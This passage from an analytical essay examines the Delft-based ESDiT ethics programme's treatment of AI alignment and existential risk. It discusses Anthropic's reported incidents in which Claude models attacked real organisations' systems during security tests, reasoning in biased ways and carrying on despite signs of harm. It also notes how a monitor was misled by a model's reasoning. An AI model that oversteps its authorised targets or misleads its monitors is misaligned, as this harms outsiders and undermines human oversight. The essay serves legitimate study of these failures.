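Recent events at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, show how the two approaches differ in practice. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and assessed the first three in depth. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to target.

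In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now identifies two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

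Applying tracking and tracing to these incidents is an illustration, not ESDiT's analysis. The testers' relevant reasons were presumably to have the exercise solved without harming outsiders. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded tests, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. This is very close to an experimental test of tracking, because it shows what a model would have done if the facts had looked different.

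Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, did badly. It was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when there were clearer signs that its surroundings were real, but it barely changed its actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so it could respond to the relevant reason but had hardly looked for it. An internal research model stopped in the original test once it realised its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Its good behaviour in the original test is therefore no better evidence of tracking than the wolf classifier's correct answers.

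The tracing condition is harder to judge. The people running the tests evidently didn't realise that the models were online, and Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Nobody seems to have fully understood what the system might do in that setting. But the condition requires only that someone was in a position to understand, and somebody could have checked the connection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots must check beforehand, or have others check, that their equipment will let them do their duty. By the same reasoning, responsibility for the incidents goes back at least to whoever should have checked the test environment.

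It may also stem from a training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. The company chose the version without these exercises, largely because employees found it much more usable. The company had also worried that the exercises made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

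Anthropic blames the models only partly, since it believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. But it wants Claude to behave well even when other safeguards fail. In a later experiment, its researchers gave a partly trained Mythos 5 a wider range of such exercises. This version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

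That result weakens van de Poel's first objection to machine ethics, at least in its practical form, because a model may not need anything like human moral understanding to become better at stopping when it should. Relying on training alone would still be unwise, because Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

The incidents also complicate his call for transparency, because more information about a system can make oversight worse if the information is misleading. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, because the claim that everything was simulated led it to classify the actions as permissible. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

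All of this evidence comes from the company whose models were involved. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation.

### Is alignment a problem of governance?

A tracing analysis of the incidents ends with people and their decisions, and some writers on alignment think the whole subject should be approached that way. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) compares AI to an employee or official with a delegated task. Things can go wrong because the system's objective is poorly specified, because the people relying on it cannot see what it is doing, or because the people it affects want different things.

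LaCroix's example is predictive policing. Arrest records are a biased substitute for what the police want to know, and the communities most affected have the least power to correct the system. Fixing the system's objective would not give them that power. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. He offers this as an addition to technical research. LaCroix works at Durham University in England, so interest in the institutions around AI is not limited to Dutch researchers.

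Engineers commonly complain that calls for justice or inclusion, even if they are right, give them nothing specific to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". The complaint has less force against the Delft philosophers than against many other ethicists, since the values hierarchy is meant to turn values into requirements. But a requirement such as "respond to the relevant moral reasons" doesn't specify a training method, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave much of the work of developing one to others.

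### How often do the two communities collaborate?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety, covering 2020 to 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow these down to 6,442 relevant papers. Only 609 of them, or 9.5%, contained keywords from both fields.

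They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The headline figure of 83.1% is evidence of separation, but it does not mean that four fifths of researchers keep to one field, because Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of these authors as mixed, meaning that their papers drew on both fields' keywords. The three percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration counts as safety with safety, ethics with ethics, or one with the other, so the calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side.

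A second measure also points to a modest gap. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, but their evidence for this is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few authors have many collaborators.

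None of these figures measures ESDiT. Roytburg and Miller left out journals and books, where van de Poel, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published their work on values and control. A Delft philosopher who wrote only for journals would not appear in the data, even if all their co-authors were alignment researchers.

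## How far does ESDiT deal with catastrophic and existential risk?

ESDiT's philosophers have written seriously about one possible catastrophe, an attempt to engineer the climate that goes wrong, but they have paid much less attention to catastrophes caused by AI. It is therefore too broad to say that the programme engages little with catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a vast scale, while existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects. A climate intervention that went wrong could be catastrophic without being existential.

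ESDiT is too large a programme for any single document to establish how far it deals with catastrophic and existential risk. The best evidence of its shared priorities is the work it presents as its own, such as its introductory book and its conferences. The work of individual members shows what those leave out.

### The introductory book

ESDiT's introductory book, published in September 2023, has more than thirty contributors and four case studies, on social media, social robots, climate engineering and artificial wombs. The terms "existential risk", "superintelligence", "AI safety" and "AI alignment" never appear in the first 127 pages, which contain the introduction, the first three case studies and about half of the fourth. "Existential" appears there once, in a list of the kinds of challenge that disruption can bring, and "catastrophic" appears twice, both times about the climate. The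 contributors mention extinction more often, but they mean the extinction of other species.

Word counts can miss a discussion of catastrophic or existential risk that uses other terms, and the chapter on social robots is the most likely place to find one. In it, Sven Nyholm and his co-authors discuss ChatGPT and LaMDA, the Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers declared sentient. They mainly ask whether people mistake such systems for persons, whether a robot could ever deserve moral consideration, and whether robots will crowd out human relationships.

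Nyholm and his co-authors mention loss of control in only one clause, where they warn against developing technologies "that we lose control over". They refer readers to a paper by Nyholm on the "control problem", a phrase AI safety researchers also use. One of their suggestions is a warning system that tells people what a particular robot can do. This would help someone who overestimates a care robot, but it would do little if a system's own developers had misunderstood it.

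### Climate engineering as a catastrophic risk

The chapter on climate engineering, led by Behnam Taebi and Dominic Lenzi, takes as its most controversial example stratospheric aerosol injection, the spraying of particles high into the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. Supporters say it would be fairly cheap. It might lower the average global temperature, but it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of people poorly placed to adapt. A single country, or even one very rich person, could go ahead alone.

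Nobody can test the method fully in advance, because much of the uncertainty will remain until someone uses it on the real climate. Taebi, Lenzi and their co-authors connect this to what philosophers of science call inductive risk. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, so a climate model that is good enough for a journal article may not be good enough to justify deployment.

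They also discuss a gamble described by the philosopher Henry Shue. Governments can cut emissions more slowly now if they assume that later generations will remove carbon dioxide from the air on a very large scale. If the removal technologies fail, those generations will suffer the consequences without having agreed to the risk.

These problems are familiar from debates about advanced AI. One reckless actor may be enough to cause the harm, a full trial may be impossible, and some of the people at risk cannot be consulted. But Taebi, Lenzi and their co-authors mostly treat these problems as questions of justice. They ask who would decide and who would be harmed, and spend much less time on how likely the worst outcomes are or whether societies could recover from them.

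Ben Hofbauer, who contributed to that chapter, took the subject further in his Delft doctoral thesis, *Governing Prometheus* (2024), supervised by Taebi and Ibo van de Poel. He argues that even research on aerosol injection can create a systemic risk, meaning a risk that harm in one part of a complex system will spread and bring down the whole. His examples are the 2008 housing crash and the Covid-19 pandemic. Here the system at risk is the energy transition, because politicians may lose interest in cutting emissions if they come to believe that a technical remedy is on its way.

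Hofbauer also examines lock-in, which occurs when a technology becomes so entrenched that a society can no longer easily give it up. He concludes that whether lock-in is wrong depends on which values it entrenches and how far people can, and should be able to, reverse them. This seems right, since few people would object to a lasting ban on slavery. Lock-in also bears on existential risk, because humanity could lose its future prospects if bad values became permanent. Hofbauer's subject is narrower, but his question about reversibility applies just as well to governments or companies that come to depend on AI.

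### The 2026 conference and recent work

ESDiT and 4TU.Ethics scheduled their joint conference for 4 to 6 November 2026 in Wageningen. In 4TU.Ethics' *International conference on Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times*, the organisers connect AI, synthetic biology and quantum technologies with climate change, authoritarianism and geopolitical tensions. 4TU.Ethics' *Registration Conference Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times open* (2026) lists seven tracks, on subjects such as conceptual disruption, environmental philosophy, health and emotions, and solidarity. None is named after existential risk or AI safety. Talks on either could have fitted into a track such as "ethics at scale", so the track titles show what the organisers chose to emphasise rather than everything speakers discussed.

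However, one of the keynote speakers, the University of Exeter political philosopher Catriona McKinnon, works on existential risk. She came to it through climate change, not AI. Taebi and Lenzi's chapter cites her worry that a "geoclique" of the rich and powerful would control solar geoengineering. Her paper *Endangering humanity: an international crime?* (2017) argues that international criminal law should cover conduct that puts humanity's survival at risk.

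Recent theoretical work follows the book's pattern. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) offer a new definition meant to pick out the technologies that need ethical analysis because they are disruptive. Their examples include deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control, which have changed social life or may do so but are not existential threats.

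### Is existential risk a Western concept?

The clearest sign of interest in existential risk is a doctoral position that Delft advertised in 2024 as part of ESDiT. According to TU Delft's *PhD Position on Intercultural Perspectives on the Ethics of Existential Risk*, the concept of existential risk comes from a particular, Western-centred kind of moral thinking, which influences what people consider valuable and worth protecting when they try to prevent such risks. The successful candidate would use non-Western philosophy to ask why reducing these risks matters, and for whom.

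The job advertisement states this view without arguing for it, and a concept's origin does not show that it is mistaken. The criticism is strongest against the second half of the definition, because what counts as losing humanity's prospects depends on which futures are worth having. People who hope that humanity will settle other planets and people who hope that it will live modestly on this one could disagree about whether a given future was a catastrophe, though they would disagree far less about extinction.

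Non-Western traditions may even strengthen the case for preventing extinction. Taebi, Lenzi and their co-authors cite the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who wrote that in African communities no duty is more pressing than looking after resources for posterity. He thought a traditional African would be baffled that Western philosophers debate whether the unborn have rights at all. An intercultural approach could give people new reasons to care about existential risk, including some that don't depend on adding up the welfare of enormous future populations.

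TU Delft planned for the project to start in December 2024 and last four years, so the thesis would not be due until late 2028. The advertisement is good evidence that ESDiT was willing to fund work on existential risk, but it is not evidence that the work has produced results.

One of the three supervisors was Kritika Maheshwari, an assistant professor at Delft and an ESDiT fellow. She lists reviews of three books on existential risk or human extinction, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. In 2024 she visited the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre closely associated with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. She has also spoken about existential risk from AI on a panel for the Existential Risk Observatory.

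In her opinion pieces, she takes existential risk seriously but is sceptical about some of the alarm over AI. The title of one called on the new Dutch cabinet to prioritise existential risks, while another urged readers not to exaggerate the threat of AI. These positions are compatible because pandemics and nuclear war are also possible existential risks.

In her more academic work, Maheshwari asks whether it is wrong to expose people to a risk even if nobody gets hurt. If it is, a company that exposes the public to a small chance of disaster may owe people something even if the disaster never happens. AI safety researchers need an answer to this question, and they cannot get one by measuring a model's behaviour.

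### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, then both at Eindhoven, addressed the argument for existential risk from AI more directly in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They identify two premises in the standard version of the argument. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people will lose control of it. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Together, these premises imply that a superintelligent system might pursue something pointless or harmful and nobody would be able to stop it.

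Müller and Cannon argue that the two premises rely on different kinds of intelligence. They think the first, that machines will surpass us in intelligence, requires general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. An agent with general intelligence could also think about its ends, and might conclude that some are not worth pursuing. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow, and if it means the same thing in both, Müller and Cannon argue that at least one premise is false. They accept that badly designed or badly used AI could still do very serious damage.

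An obvious reply is that instrumental intelligence may be enough for people to lose control. A system that was much better than people at planning, persuasion and programming could outmanoeuvre them without considering whether its goals were worthwhile. The ability to examine one's goals also does not guarantee better ones, since an agent has to judge them by values it already has, and many thoughtful people have done terrible things after reflection.

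The security-test incidents at Anthropic modestly support this reply, since Claude Mythos 5 could acknowledge possible harm and still carry on. Mythos 5 is not superintelligent, so the incidents can't show how a superintelligent system would behave, but they make it unwise to assume that greater intelligence will bring better goals. Müller and Cannon's argument is most effective against people who treat the standard version as a proof, and much weaker as a case that the risk is small.

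Eindhoven is one of ESDiT's core partners, but neither philosopher contributed to the introductory book. Nyholm and his co-authors cite Müller there as an opponent of robot rights. The two philosophers' paper is better evidence of the debate at Dutch technical universities than of ESDiT's own position.

### Why has AI catastrophe received so little attention?

Only some of the possible reasons are on record. One is van de Poel's view that an AI takeover is unrealistic for the foreseeable future. In the introduction to the book, he and his co-authors describe a field that works closely with engineers and tries to raise ethical questions early in a technology's development. That approach favours technologies that somebody is already building. It is a weaker reason to leave out advanced AI now that the dangerous systems are no longer hypothetical and companies are testing models that have broken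 into real organisations.

Another possible reason is the objection to speculative ethics that the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann made in *If and Then* (2007), which is about nanotechnology. He complained that ethicists start by supposing that something might become possible and then slip into treating it as something society must prepare for, so that remote possibilities take attention away from present problems. Hofbauer's thesis has a section on the question, so the objection is familiar within ESDiT.

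It cannot explain the pattern by itself, because ESDiT's philosophers are willing to speculate about other things. In the chapter on artificial wombs, Lily Frank, Julia Hermann and their co-authors consider a future in which a fetus develops entirely outside the body. They call any claims about this "highly speculative" and admit that it may never be possible. They still explore it through scenarios of how technology and morality might change together, because these help people see what is at stake while the technology is being developed. The same reason would justify discussing scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

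The funding explanation is also an inference, and a rather weak one. Dutch and European funding for responsible innovation did encourage work on technologies close to practical use. But ESDiT's own grant pays for ten years of fundamental research, and the Delft position shows that the programme could fund work on existential risk when it chose to.

The programme's central question probably explains more. ESDiT looks for technologies that leave people unsure how to apply their concepts, as the ventilator did with the concept of death. Human extinction would be an enormous social disruption by the book's definition, but it is not hard to classify, and nobody would be left to revise concepts. This would also explain why existential risk entered the programme as a recent concept in need of examination, which is how the Delft advertisement presents it. Other ESDiT researchers have examined nature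 and control in much the same way.

### The case for closer attention

In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

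The question of inductive risk that Taebi, Lenzi and their co-authors asked about climate models also applies to the review. METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably true but the evidence for it was inadequate. Whether "probably true" is good enough depends on what would happen if the conclusion were false, who would suffer, and whether they had any say in taking the risk. More testing can improve the estimate of the risk, but it cannot determine how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on everyone else.

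ESDiT's principles already point towards this subject. Van de Poel describes the introduction of AI as a moral experiment and wants developers to keep it reversible. Such an experiment is acceptable only if people can survive its failures and correct them, so he has good reason to ask which failures would make correction impossible, even if he thinks a takeover unlikely. Taebi, Lenzi and their co-authors discuss irreversible harm to the climate despite uncertainty, and suggest that any use of climate engineering should stay as reversible as is realistically possible. Applying a similar condition to advanced AI would require working out which of its uses people could still undo.
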